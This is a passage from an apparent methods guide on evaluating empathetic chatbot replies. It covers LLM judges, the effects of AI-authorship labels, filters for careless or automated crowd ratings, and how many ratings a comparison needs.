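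LLM judges can also give higher scores than experts. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four LLM judges with three clinical experts on 1,000 conversations, each with ten replies. The LLMs scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did. They ranked the nine systems in much the same order as the experts, with a consistency of 0.84 to 0.91, but these figures are uncertain because there were so few systems. GPT-4o's figure could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.89. Agreement on empathy dropped to between 0.29 and 0.50 when the scores also had to match in level. For relevance, even the ranking was unreliable for most of the judges, probably in part because nearly all the systems scored well.

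Studies that compare a model's ratings with the crowd's usually find that the model agrees with the crowd's average at least as well as a single worker does. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which is about whether AI assistants leave people in control of their decisions, 468 Prolific workers rated 900 replies. Agreement (alpha) was 0.58 between OpenAI's o3 and the workers' average, and 0.32 between one worker and the average of the others. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of empathetic medical dialogues in Japanese, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores correlated moderately or strongly with crowd workers' scores for most of the systems it judged, but not for GPT.

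However, it is easier to match the average of several ratings than to match one person's rating. Suppose one expert gives a reply a 1 and another gives it a 5. A model that gives it a 3 matches their average exactly, while each expert is two points off. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooled labels often made LLM judges look as good as people or better when the human raters disagreed. It studied ratings of computer code, but the same arithmetic applies to empathy. On endorsing, Chi and colleagues' models scored 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average, while the experts scored 0.40 against each other. The researchers warn against concluding that the models outperformed the experts.

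Agreement between two models also doesn't prove that their ratings are correct, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Qwen and Claude agreed with each other (0.75 to 0.78) more than either agreed with the experts.

On this evidence, a language model can take over much of the work of applying clear criteria if researchers check it on their own questions. They could have two or three experts and a crowd rate the same hundred or so replies, and keep the two panels' scores separate. For each panel, they should report how well its members agree, how closely the model's scores follow the panel's, and how much of the variation in the panel's scores depends on which system wrote the reply. If almost none of it does, either the systems are equally good or the panel can't tell them apart. Adding a few deliberately bad replies, such as "I'm glad to hear that" after the death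 of someone's mother, would show which explanation is right.

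## Does the judge need to be the person in the conversation?

The experts, crowd workers and language models who rate replies to Dana are all outsiders. They read what she wrote and have to imagine how a reply would feel to her before they score it, which Dana herself would not have to do.

Svikhnushina, Filippova and Pu (2022) argue in *iEval* that outsiders are the wrong judges of empathy, because only the person having an emotion knows all of it. They give the example of a hotel guest who complains that the room is too cold, which an observer who likes cool rooms may think is trivial.

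The reasons for using judges who weren't in the conversation are mostly practical. They can rate a conversation without having to hold one first, and they can reread a line before scoring it. They can also judge every system's reply to the same message, whereas live chats soon diverge. Several outside judges can rate the same reply, but each conversation has only one user, so nobody can check whether another user would have felt the same.

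Earlier comparisons give some reason to doubt ratings from people who weren't in the conversation. Annotators' ratings barely correlated with those of the Alexa users who had held the conversations. Crowd workers agreed only weakly with the people who had sought support, though experts agreed with them even less.

### Chatting first, then judging

In *iEval*, the same crowd workers talked to the chatbots and rated them. Svikhnushina and colleagues took 480 situations from the test conversations in EmpatheticDialogues, half happy and half unhappy, and gave two to each of 240 American workers on Mechanical Turk. For each situation, the worker imagined being the person in it and discussed it with four chatbots in random order. The opening message was already written, and each chatbot replied three times. Each worker had eight conversations, for a total of 1,920 dialogues.

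Workers scored each of the four chatbots from 1 to 5 for politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and making sense. They then sorted the chatbots into "Bad", "Okay" and "Good", with ties allowed. The sorting was meant to reduce the effect of some workers being stricter than others. The whole task took 20.6 minutes on average and paid $2.50, or about $7.30 an hour.

The four chatbots are long out of date. Blender was the small version of BlenderBot, and MIME mirrored the user's emotion. MEED was designed to imitate the different things empathetic listeners do, such as asking questions, and Plain was a model of the same size without that feature.

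Blender ranked first in both happy and unhappy conversations, though it did better in happy ones, and MIME ranked last. MEED beat Plain in happy situations and lost to it in unhappy ones. Svikhnushina and colleagues suspect that MEED's general questions caused this. "What kind of dish is it?" is a reasonable reply to someone waiting for a new cookery book. But when a worker played someone terrified by shooting in the neighbourhood, MEED twice responded with a question about what kind of guns, and the worker rated it "Bad". In the same situation, Plain twice replied that it didn't have any guns either and was rated "Okay". The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on reading examples.

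The workers in *iEval* were acting, which weakens the argument behind the method. Someone told to imagine being afraid of gunfire knows no more about that fear than a reader with the same description. The worker does know what it is like to type a message, wait, and get a question about guns in return, so *iEval* captures the experience of receiving a reply, though not as someone who really needed one.

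Empathy also mattered less to the workers than making sense, with weights of 0.35 and 1.01 in a statistical model of how they sorted the chatbots. Current language models nearly always make sense, so the results of the same task today would probably depend much more on the other qualities.

### The same dialogues, read by outsiders

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, gave the 1,920 dialogues to new workers on Mechanical Turk, who answered the same questions without having talked to the chatbots. Three workers judged each dialogue, and they hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating.

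The table compares how strongly three factors affected the overall ratings. The F statistic measures how much variation a factor explains relative to the unexplained variation, and a value near 1 is about what chance would give.

| What might affect the rating | Participants (F) | Outside readers (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot it was | 257.9 | 85.1 |
| Whether the situation was happy or unhappy | 43.2 | 0.9 |
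| Whether a chatbot's standing depended on the mood | 9.8 | 1.4 |

The readers still saw differences between the chatbots, but only one chatbot was clearly different from the rest. Mood no longer had an effect, and MEED and Plain no longer swapped places.

The average scores from the two groups had an ordinary correlation of 0.97, but their rank correlation, which considers only the order, was 0.61 and could have been due to chance. The rank correlation seems to cover eight averages, one for each chatbot in each mood. A single chatbot far from the others can produce a correlation of 0.97 even if the groups disagree about the order of the rest. A researcher could have used either group to identify the outlier, but not to choose between chatbots of similar quality.

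For individual dialogues, the correlation between readers and participants was only 0.32. Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that outside judgements don't reflect the experience of the people in the conversation. But noise among the readers explains part of this. If one reader's overall rating has a reliability of about 0.11, the average of three has a reliability of

3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) ≈ 0.27

A score's correlation with anything else normally can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, which here is about 0.52. A correlation of 0.32 is therefore moderate for readers this inconsistent. Noise in the participants' own scores would lower the limit further.

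GPT-4, also an outsider to the conversations, rated the same transcripts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the participants'. Its instructions came from a method designed to approximate participants' scores, which gave it an advantage over the human readers. Still, its result shows that the transcripts contained a good deal of information about the participants' ratings that the readers missed. The readers may have been rushing. A task took them 7.6 minutes on average, and if it covered eight dialogues, as the original did, they spent less than a minute reading and scoring each one.

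That also weakens the claim that outside readers are cheaper. Three readers at 7.6 minutes each take 22.8 minutes in total, slightly longer than one participant needed to hold the conversations and rate them. Readers save money mainly when the dialogues already exist, as they do in EmpatheticDialogues.

The comparison also treats the participants' scores as correct. Someone pretending to be delighted may rate every chatbot more generously than someone pretending to be devastated, and then the effect of mood would be weak evidence about the chatbots. The data can't show whether this happened, because each dialogue had only one participant.

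Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people to describe something that really happened to them and then rate single replies to it. If Dana wrote about her mother's bedroom for a study, she could rate one reply from each system, in random order. Every system would get the same message, and the judge would be the person who wrote it. Outside readers could score the same replies to show how well their scores can substitute for hers. The method covers only the first reply, because Dana's next message would depend on which reply she was answering.

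### When the judge knows that a machine wrote it

Psychologists have used this design to study how much the supposed author of a reply matters. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had people on Prolific record a description of a complicated situation in their lives. Half then got a reply from another participant and half from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers kept the two kinds of reply to a similar length. Before each person rated the reply, the researchers told them it came from a human or from Bing Chat, regardless of its true source.

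*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean teaching page on statistics, reanalyses the study's public data from 455 people. On a seven-point scale, people felt more heard by replies that Bing Chat had written (5.74) than by those from humans (5.17). But the label had a slightly larger effect in the opposite direction:

| Question | Told "AI" | Told "human" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How heard the person felt | 5.13 | 5.81 | 0.7 |
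| How accurately the reply captured what they had said | 5.44 | 5.75 | 0.3 |
| How well the responder understood them | 5.09 | 5.80 | 0.7 |
| How connected they felt to the responder | 3.94 | 4.88 | 0.9 |

For feeling heard, the effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of the scores) was 0.49, conventionally a medium effect. The label lowered scores as much for human-written replies as for machine-written ones. Correctly labelled replies from Bing Chat and from humans therefore scored about the same.

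The difference was smallest for the question about the reply's accuracy and largest for the question about the relationship with whoever wrote it. This makes sense, since people can check a summary against their own story without caring who wrote it, but it is harder to feel connected to Bing Chat.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI system wrote all the replies and only the label varied. In one study, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI system supposedly wrote to them. Those who believed a person had written the reply found it more empathic, with an effect size of 0.34. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study with a newer model and 272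 people and found an effect size of 0.47. The replication was much smaller, so the two figures are compatible.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the AI label made almost no difference when Rubin and colleagues had the model write replies that focused on understanding, but that it mattered for replies that expressed shared feelings or concern. One explanation, from the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, is that people value empathy partly for the time and effort it takes the other person. An AI label should therefore lower ratings of the reply to Dana that says "Reading that made me want to cry" more than ratings of the one that says "While you leave the room alone, it's still hers."

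People can react this way without an AI label. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected AI had helped with a reply rated it as less empathic, even when the reply was attributed to a human. Zhao found a weaker tendency in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) found that advice attributed to a person with AI help scored no higher for empathy than advice attributed to AI alone. Both scored lower than advice attributed to a person alone (effect sizes of 0.26 and 0.27). The labels had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand, so they probably have little effect on fluency ratings.

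### Do outside readers mind as much?

The person who receives a reply has more reason to care who wrote it than an outside reader does. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked outside readers to rate relationship advice on five-point scales. People wrote half of the 100 texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half. Labelling a text as AI-written had no statistically significant effect in the first experiment, with 641 readers. In the second, with 500, it lowered ratings of overall quality (effect size 0.26) and of how far the author seemed to share the person's emotions (0.21).

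In the first experiment, the average rating was lowest under the AI label in all eight comparisons, so "no effect" is a bit too strong, although the differences were small. At the end, 31% of readers couldn't recall the label, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. For the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page, with an icon, and the share who couldn't recall it fell to 17%.

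In the first experiment, readers who got no information about the author gave average ratings within 0.07 points of those from readers who believed a human had written everything. However, Festor and colleagues had deliberately picked the texts that earlier judges found most human-sounding, so readers of ordinary chatbot replies might well have guessed differently.

Labels have a clearer effect when readers see human and AI replies next to each other. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) showed readers pairs of replies to short descriptions of someone's experience, one from GPT-4 and one from a person. On a five-point compassion scale, GPT-4 led trained crisis-line volunteers by 0.83 points when readers weren't told who wrote each reply, and by 0.38 when they were. Its lead over people selected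 for writing good replies fell from 0.65 to 0.27 when readers were told. The labels could also have raised the scores of the human replies, so these figures may overstate the penalty for AI.

### What to tell the raters about the author

Even the smaller effects are large enough to distort a comparison. Individual empathy ratings in the 2019 study by Rashkin and colleagues had a spread of about 1.2 points, so an effect size of 0.34 would be 0.34 × 1.2 ≈ 0.4 points. Human replies scored 0.11 points higher on empathy than the best system in that study. The conversion is rough, because the 0.34 comes from people rating replies to their own stories, but it suggests that a label on only one side could reverse such a result.

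All the replies in a comparison should therefore come with the same description of their author. If programs wrote them all, the simplest choice is to say so, because it is true and Dana also knows she is writing to a program. The label will probably lower the scores somewhat, so they shouldn't go in the same table as scores from a study that didn't mention AI.

If some of the replies come from people, researchers can tell raters, "Some of these replies were written by people and some by computer programs. We won't tell you which." Saying nothing is worse, because raters will guess, and each will start from a different assumption. Telling them that a person wrote everything would remove some of the suspicion, but that is a lie, and researchers who told it had to explain it afterwards.

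An even-handed instruction doesn't stop raters from guessing who wrote each reply. Tom may think a long, polished message is machine-written and rate it half a point lower, while taking a clumsy one as human. After the last rating, the researcher can ask him who he thinks wrote each reply and check whether the ones he suspected scored lower. Asking earlier would make him focus on spotting the machine's replies.

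Changing the wording of the items can also reduce the effect. Yin and colleagues' results suggest asking what the reply does ("How well does the reply capture Dana's feelings?") rather than what the responder is like ("How well does the responder understand Dana?"). The effect is harder to reduce for questions about warmth, because the same sentence may seem warmer from a person than from a program.

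## How are careless and automated answers caught?

Some workers rate Dana's conversation without reading it. Someone who clicks 4 on every question earns the same as Tom in a fraction of the time, and their 4s look the same as his in the data. Researchers therefore screen workers before the task and include checks in it.

### Who gets in

Workers usually need a minimum approval rate, the share of their past tasks that clients accepted. This is a weak filter because clients rarely reject work. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers had a rate of 98% or more. When the researchers raised their own requirement from 90% to 99%, the share of ratings that came from implausibly fast workers hardly changed.

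High thresholds are also hard on newcomers. A single rejection lowers the approval rate of someone with 50 finished tasks to 98%, while someone with 5,000 tasks and 50 rejections still has 99%. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed MTurk workers, whose median answer for a reasonable threshold was 98%.

Country limits are meant to ensure that raters know the language. When Karpinska and colleagues had workers rate the same human-written stories for coherence, those from English-speaking countries gave an average of 4.11 on the first day, while workers elsewhere gave 3.45. But workers can hide where they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that researchers showed pictures of everyday objects to workers with a record of bad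 data, and 96% of the workers used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. A short language test would be better than a country limit because it wouldn't exclude fluent speakers who live elsewhere.

### Checks inside the task

An attention question might read "Please choose 'very cold' here". It catches people who don't read the questions, but passing it doesn't prove that a worker read the conversation. Careful people also fail now and then when their minds wander, so one failure isn't a good reason to throw out a worker's ratings.

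Reading time is more directly relevant. Dana's conversation, including the reply to be rated, has 92 words, which takes most people 20 to 25 seconds to read, so a ten-second minimum would catch only workers who can't have read it. Mechanical Turk's own clock overstated reading time because it kept running while workers held several tasks open, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker averaged 360 seconds per story by the site's clock and 22 by theirs. They then excluded everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds for a story of up to 150 words, which removed about 42% of their ratings.

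Workers who know that a task has a minimum time can do other things until it passes, as 41.5% of respondents said they did in the survey by Huang and colleagues. Researchers can also set the minimum too low. Aicher, Hillmann and colleagues (2024), in *Factors in Crowdsourcing for Evaluation of Complex Dialogue Systems*, dropped 90 of 292 workers for giving contradictory answers to control questions, reporting problems with the task, or rushing. But their minimum time for the introduction was 30 seconds, although the introduction included a video that lasted at least 92 seconds.

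Repeated items test whether a worker gives the same reply a similar score twice. Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale will land within one point of their earlier score 13 times out of 25, so a single repeat catches fewer than half of these workers. Three repeats catch about 86%. A worker who always clicks 4 will pass every repeat. Honest raters also change their minds. When two English teachers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues rescored the stories they had disagreed about most, one of them changed their earlier score in about 20% of cases.

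*Decoy responses* are planted replies that deserve a low score. Morris and Picard used them in *Crowdsourcing Collective Emotional Intelligence* (2012), which tested whether guidance helps workers write more empathetic messages to stressed strangers. Seventy Mechanical Turk workers rated the messages from 1 to 7. The researchers mixed four decoys, two off-topic and two rude, in with the 34 real messages, and dropped five raters who didn't respond appropriately to them.

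The guided messages averaged 5.71 for empathy and the unguided ones 4.14. Even if the five dropped raters had given every guided message a 1 and every unguided one a 7, the guided messages would still have averaged about a point higher, so the result didn't depend on excluding them.

Four decoys catch nearly everyone who clicks at random. A random clicker has a 3 in 7 chance of passing each decoy by giving it a 1, 2 or 3, so the chance of passing all four is (3/7)⁴, or about 3%. Decoys don't catch someone who gives everything a low score, so the set should also include a plainly good reply. Workers can spot a rude decoy without reading Dana's message, so a better decoy is a kind reply that makes no sense after it, such as "What a relief! All that night school has paid off."

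### Putting a broken system among the real ones

A few planted replies can only sort workers as passing or failing. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* describes a stricter method, which tests whether each worker's scores separate good systems from a bad one. Each Mechanical Turk worker chatted with six systems in random order and rated each conversation on seven statements from 0 to 100. Five systems were real. The researchers made the sixth deliberately bad by having it answer with random lines from its training data, with some words replaced by words from another dialogue.

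The researchers then compared each worker's scores for the damaged system with the same worker's scores for the real ones. They kept only workers who scored the damaged system lower by more than chance would explain (p < 0.05). In the first run, 173 of 249 workers (69.5%) passed. In a repeat with the same set-up, 56.0% passed, and in a third run with set topics, 69.0% passed.

These losses are far larger than the 7% in the 2012 study, but some of the workers who failed may not have been careless. The real systems were early and often poor, so an honest worker might have found the damaged one only slightly worse. Still, the filter seems to have removed a lot of noise. Pairs of workers who failed agreed with each other almost at random, while the most common correlation between pairs who passed was between 0.6 and 0.7. Part of that difference may come from the filter itself, since two workers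 who both score the damaged system low already agree about that system.

The average scores of the ten real systems had a correlation of 0.969 between the first two runs. That is very high, though averaging each system's scores over dozens of conversations also cancels out random errors.

Workers who failed spent 7.0 minutes on each conversation in the first run, compared with 6.5 for those who passed, so a time limit would have missed most of the workers who failed.

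The same method could work for single replies if each worker rates enough of them. Suppose Tom rates ten replies for empathy and one comes from a damaged system. He would rate that reply lowest by luck one time in ten, so no test could reach the 5% threshold. With two damaged replies, the chance that he rates both lowest by luck is 1 in 45, or about 2%.

### Workers and teachers

Karpinska and colleagues tested whether workers who pass the ordinary filters can tell good text from bad. They used 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. GPT-2's stories were grammatical but often went off topic. Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5. Every worker had an approval rate above 90%, at least 1,000 approved tasks and an address in an English-speaking country. Three English teachers scored the same stories.

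| Who rated, and how | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, a week between the two kinds | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Workers, each seeing only one kind | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, seeing both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |

The ranges cover three identical runs on different days, each with new workers. On the worst day, workers rated the human stories only 0.02 points higher than GPT-2's for relevance, while the teachers rated them 1.28 points higher.

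Karpinska and colleagues blame careless reading for part of this, and 42% of ratings came from very fast workers, which supports their explanation. But workers recruited through the same filters scored the two stories 0.79 apart when both were on the screen, so many of them could tell the difference and had only lacked a standard of comparison. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most workers rated only one or two. Practice replies, some good and some bad, would give workers that standard before their scores count.

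Rating 200 stories cost $144 with workers and $187.50 with teachers, so the teachers weren't much more expensive. But the stories are harder to read than Dana's conversation, and teachers have an obvious advantage in judging prose that they may not have in judging sympathy.

A few workers also supplied more than half of the ratings, so a couple of careless ones could badly skew the results. Smith and colleagues avoided this in their comparison of chatbots by limiting each worker to one conversation per model or pair of models.

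### When the worker uses a chatbot

All these filters target workers who aren't paying attention. Since 2023 researchers have also had to worry about workers who pass the job to a language model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so when summarising medical abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that about a third of 168 Prolific workers did so in a similar task.

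In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for AI use in an ordinary survey rather than a summarising task, the kind of work people most want to hand over. The five-minute survey, run in the summer of 2025, asked multiple-choice and written questions about drones. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if someone copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every written question, or admitted using AI. This flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small and these signs don't prove AI use, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

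Checking for fast responses would not have helped catch the suspected AI users either, since their median time was about ten minutes, against six for the others. They did worse on a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood the survey (67% right, against 91%), although the chatbots answered it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect these people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

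If that is typical, a task made up only of five-point scales should attract less AI use and more careless clicking than a written task. If workers did take their scores from a chatbot, a researcher who checked an LLM judge against those scores would partly be comparing one language model with another, and the agreement would look better than it should.

### Respondents with nobody there

Programs can now also take surveys on their own. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that such programs can pass nearly all conventional quality checks, including most of those above. Careful, consistent answers are therefore no longer good evidence that a careful person wrote them.

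Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The researchers think they mostly caught older scripted bots, because the flagged answers were poor and AI agents did better than people on nearly every measure.

Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and two of the authors work there. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. But the agents weren't necessarily designed to avoid detection, and if the detector missed the best agents, the answers it flagged would all be bad anyway. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests and reported higher figures. People whom the researchers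 had verified as human failed about 2% of the time, compared with 6% for respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch (a rival site) and 40% on Mechanical Turk.

Even by the higher figures, careless or dishonest people are a larger problem than automated answers on the sites that researchers still use. Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. Mechanical Turk has since closed, and some of its workers have presumably moved to other sites.

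### What platforms and researchers now do

Platforms have moved towards checking identity. CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, lists ID checks, more than 50 screening tests and, since February 2026, a check for non-human behaviour during a study. Prolific credits researchers with twice what they paid for any participant flagged by that last check. An ID check can confirm that a real person owns the account, but not that this person read the dialogue.

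Xu and Malkin recommend asking participants not to use AI and then asking at the end whether they did. In their trial on Prolific, suspected AI use fell from 8% to 0% after the request, which could have been chance. But the request takes almost no effort to add, and some commercial AI agents refused to continue when they encountered it. Blocking copy and paste worked badly on Mechanical Turk, where 29% of answers given under the block were useless, such as a bare "yes" to an open question.

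They also recommend open questions and a record of what people paste. The model task for Dana's conversation already asks workers to copy the words that led to a low score, so a researcher would have to ignore text pasted from the screen and look for text from elsewhere. A careless worker would find it harder to fake one sentence, in their own words, about why a reply fell short.

Any filter changes the results as well as cleaning the data. In one run by Karpinska and colleagues, removing the fast workers raised the average coherence rating of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, a shift as large as many differences between systems. Researchers should set their filtering rules before they see the scores, and publish the results with and without the workers they removed.

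### Pay and distressing stories

Good pay doesn't prevent cheating, although low pay encourages rushing. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour on both sites and still suspected most of the Mechanical Turk workers. Huang and colleagues recommend about the same rate and warn against paying far more, because workers then hurry to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them.

Workers whose answers are rejected lose the payment, and their approval rate drops, which can shut them out of later tasks. Since every filter misjudges some honest workers, it is fairer to pay everyone, as Xu and Malkin did, and leave the doubtful ratings out of the analysis.

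The stories can be hard to read, especially for a worker who recently lost a parent and opens the task to Dana's story about her mother. When Huang and colleagues asked workers what they most wanted in a sensitive task, 43% chose a general warning, 31% a specific one and 24% mental health resources. A specific warning, such as "Some of these conversations mention the death of a parent", is easy to write here and lets people decline before they start. Researchers can also mix in happy stories, keep batches short and pay workers who stop early for what they have finished. Off-topic decoys are easier on workers than rude ones, because nobody has to read a cruel reply to someone who is grieving.

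For *TuringAdvice* (2020), Mechanical Turk workers judged advice on problems people had posted on Reddit. The researchers paid at least $15 an hour, set a qualification exam, gave feedback and presented the job as a way of helping people. Many workers said the job was fun.

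## How many ratings does a comparison need, and how should they be analysed?

Even after a researcher removes careless answers, two equally good systems will get different average ratings by chance, because honest raters disagree and one system may happen to get sadder stories.

The 2019 study by Rashkin and colleagues contains both a convincing gap and an empty one. A retrieval model built on BERT scored 3.06 for empathy before it had any access to EmpatheticDialogues, and 3.71 once it had trained on that collection and could choose replies from it. The standard errors were 0.13 and 0.12, so the standard error of the difference is

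√(0.13² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.18

The gap of 0.65 is about 3.7 times that. Chance alone would produce one so large less than once in a thousand studies.

Of two other versions of the model, the one with a guess at the speaker's emotion added to the text scored 3.93, and the one with a guess at the topic scored 4.03. That gap is only about 0.6 standard errors, and the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2 in favour of the emotion version and 0.4 in favour of the topic version, so these ratings don't show which version is better.

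Readers often have to work out for themselves whether a difference is statistically significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 97 human evaluations from a 2019 language technology conference. The best result was bolded or starred in 63% of them, but only 24% included a significance test.

### Planning for a gap of a given size

A researcher can work out in advance how many ratings each system needs:

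n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here *d* is the true gap the researcher wants to detect and *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of individual ratings, which was about 1.2 for empathy in 2019. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the systems are equally good. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its *power*) of detecting the gap if it exists.

The table assumes that each rating takes a minute and that workers earn $12 an hour, and it leaves out the platform's fees.

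| True gap | Ratings per system | Pay for two systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 54 | $22 |
| 0.4 | 142 | $57 |
| 0.2 | 565 | $226 |
| 0.1 | 2,260 | $904 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many ratings, so it makes sense to decide first how small a gap would matter. In the 2018 draft of the study by Rashkin and colleagues, a gap of about 0.4 corresponded to a 3 to 1 preference when workers saw the replies side by side. A gap of 0.1 is probably too small for most users to notice.

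With 100 ratings per system, as in 2019, the true gap must be at least about 0.48 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true gap were 0.2, the chance of a significant result would be only about 22%. Any significant result would also overstate that gap, because the observed gap has to reach 0.33 to be significant.

The spread also depends on where the scores lie. If a system's average is *M* on a scale from 1 to 5, the spread can't exceed √((M − 1)(5 − M)), which is 2 points in the middle of the scale and 0 at either end. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025) calculated in *Under my umbrella* how this affects power on a seven-point scale. With 192 people, a study had at least 80% power to detect a half-point difference at the very top of the scale, but could have less than 25% in the middle.

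Fluency scores are near the top of the scale, and their standard deviation for human replies in 2019 was about 0.6. With that value, the formula gives 565 ratings per system to detect a fluency gap of 0.1, the same number as for an empathy gap of 0.2. A study large enough to compare empathy can therefore find statistically significant differences in fluency that nobody would notice while reading.

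### When one worker gives many ratings

The formula assumes that every rating is independent of the others. Ten ratings from Tom aren't, because if he is strict, all ten are low. The *design effect* measures how much this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, *m* is the number of ratings each worker gives one system, and *r* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between workers. If each worker rates ten replies from the same system and *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. A hundred ratings then give only as much information as 36 independent ones. The 565 ratings needed for a gap of 0.2 become about 1,580 per system, which requires about 317 workers for two systems.

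Mixing the systems within each worker's set largely solves this problem. If Tom rates five replies from each system, his strictness lowers both averages equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. The number of ratings needed then falls to 565 × (1 − 0.2) = 452 per system, which takes only about 91 workers. In the 2019 study, each worker's set of ten came from ten different models, so the plain formula suits it fairly well, unless a few workers rated far more sets than the rest.

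Mixing can't cancel a worker's taste, however. If Tom hates exclamation marks and one system uses them in every reply, he will mark that system down however many of its replies he reads. For *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) collected ratings of summaries from 60 Prolific workers, each of whom scored every system, and fitted a statistical model to the ratings. They used the model to simulate studies in which all the systems were equally good on average but raters still differed in strictness and taste. When only three raters did all the rating, ordinary significance tests gave a false positive in about 40% of the simulated studies, instead of the intended 5%.

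Card and colleagues' simulations lead to the same conclusion. With the variation typical of the datasets they used, three workers who each rate 100 texts per system have less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 on a five-point scale. Under the simple formula, those 300 ratings would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of only 0.27 points on the five-point scale. Most of the difference comes from the three workers' individual tastes, which adding more texts cannot average out.

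It is therefore better to have many workers rate a few replies each than to have a few workers rate many. Steen and Markert also found that, for a fixed budget, collecting one rating per summary detected differences between systems better than collecting several. One rating each of 600 replies would be more useful than three ratings each of 200. Card and colleagues recommend more workers per text, but they were considering studies that add ratings rather than redistribute a fixed number. A researcher still needs several ratings of some replies to measure agreement, but about a hundred such replies would be enough.

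Low agreement between raters doesn't necessarily make a comparison unreliable. In Steen and Markert's ratings of coherence, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.22, but when they split the data into two halves with different raters and different texts, the systems' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96. Averaging had largely removed the noise in single ratings, though a high correlation is easier to reach with only five sources (four systems and the human-written summaries).

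No simple formula accounts for raters' strictness, raters' tastes and the difficulty of the stories at once, so researchers simulate the study before running it. They estimate each kind of variation from a pilot, generate thousands of ratings with a known gap between the systems, analyse each simulated study as they would the real one, and count how often they find the gap. *Roleplay-doh* (2024), which describes a tool experts use to build simulated patients, ran 300 such simulations and concluded that five outside judges would give 80% power. That number depends on the estimates used in the simulation, and five judges are enough if their tastes are similar and the expected effect is large.

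### Can anyone average a 2 and a 4?

Every average so far treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but workers only put replies into ordered categories. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished *ordinal* scales, which give only an order, from *interval* scales, which have equal steps. Williams (2021) notes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that most psychology students learn this scheme, and that many also learn not to average ordinal data.

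The objection has some force. Suppose every reply from one system gets a 3 for how well it captures Dana's feelings, while half of a second system's replies get a 2 and half get a 5. The second system wins, with an average of 3.5 against 3. But in the model task for Dana's conversation, a 2 meant a stock phrase and a 3 meant naming the right feeling. If that step matters three times as much as any other, the five points should be worth 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The first system then wins on the same ratings, with an average of 5 against 4.5.

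Defenders of averages reply that such reversals are uncommon. If one system's share of ratings at or above each point of the scale is at least as large as the other's, its average cannot be lower, however the points are spaced. When each system has the larger share at some points, as here, no statistical method can decide whether a few excellent replies make up for the stock phrases, so the researcher has to judge.

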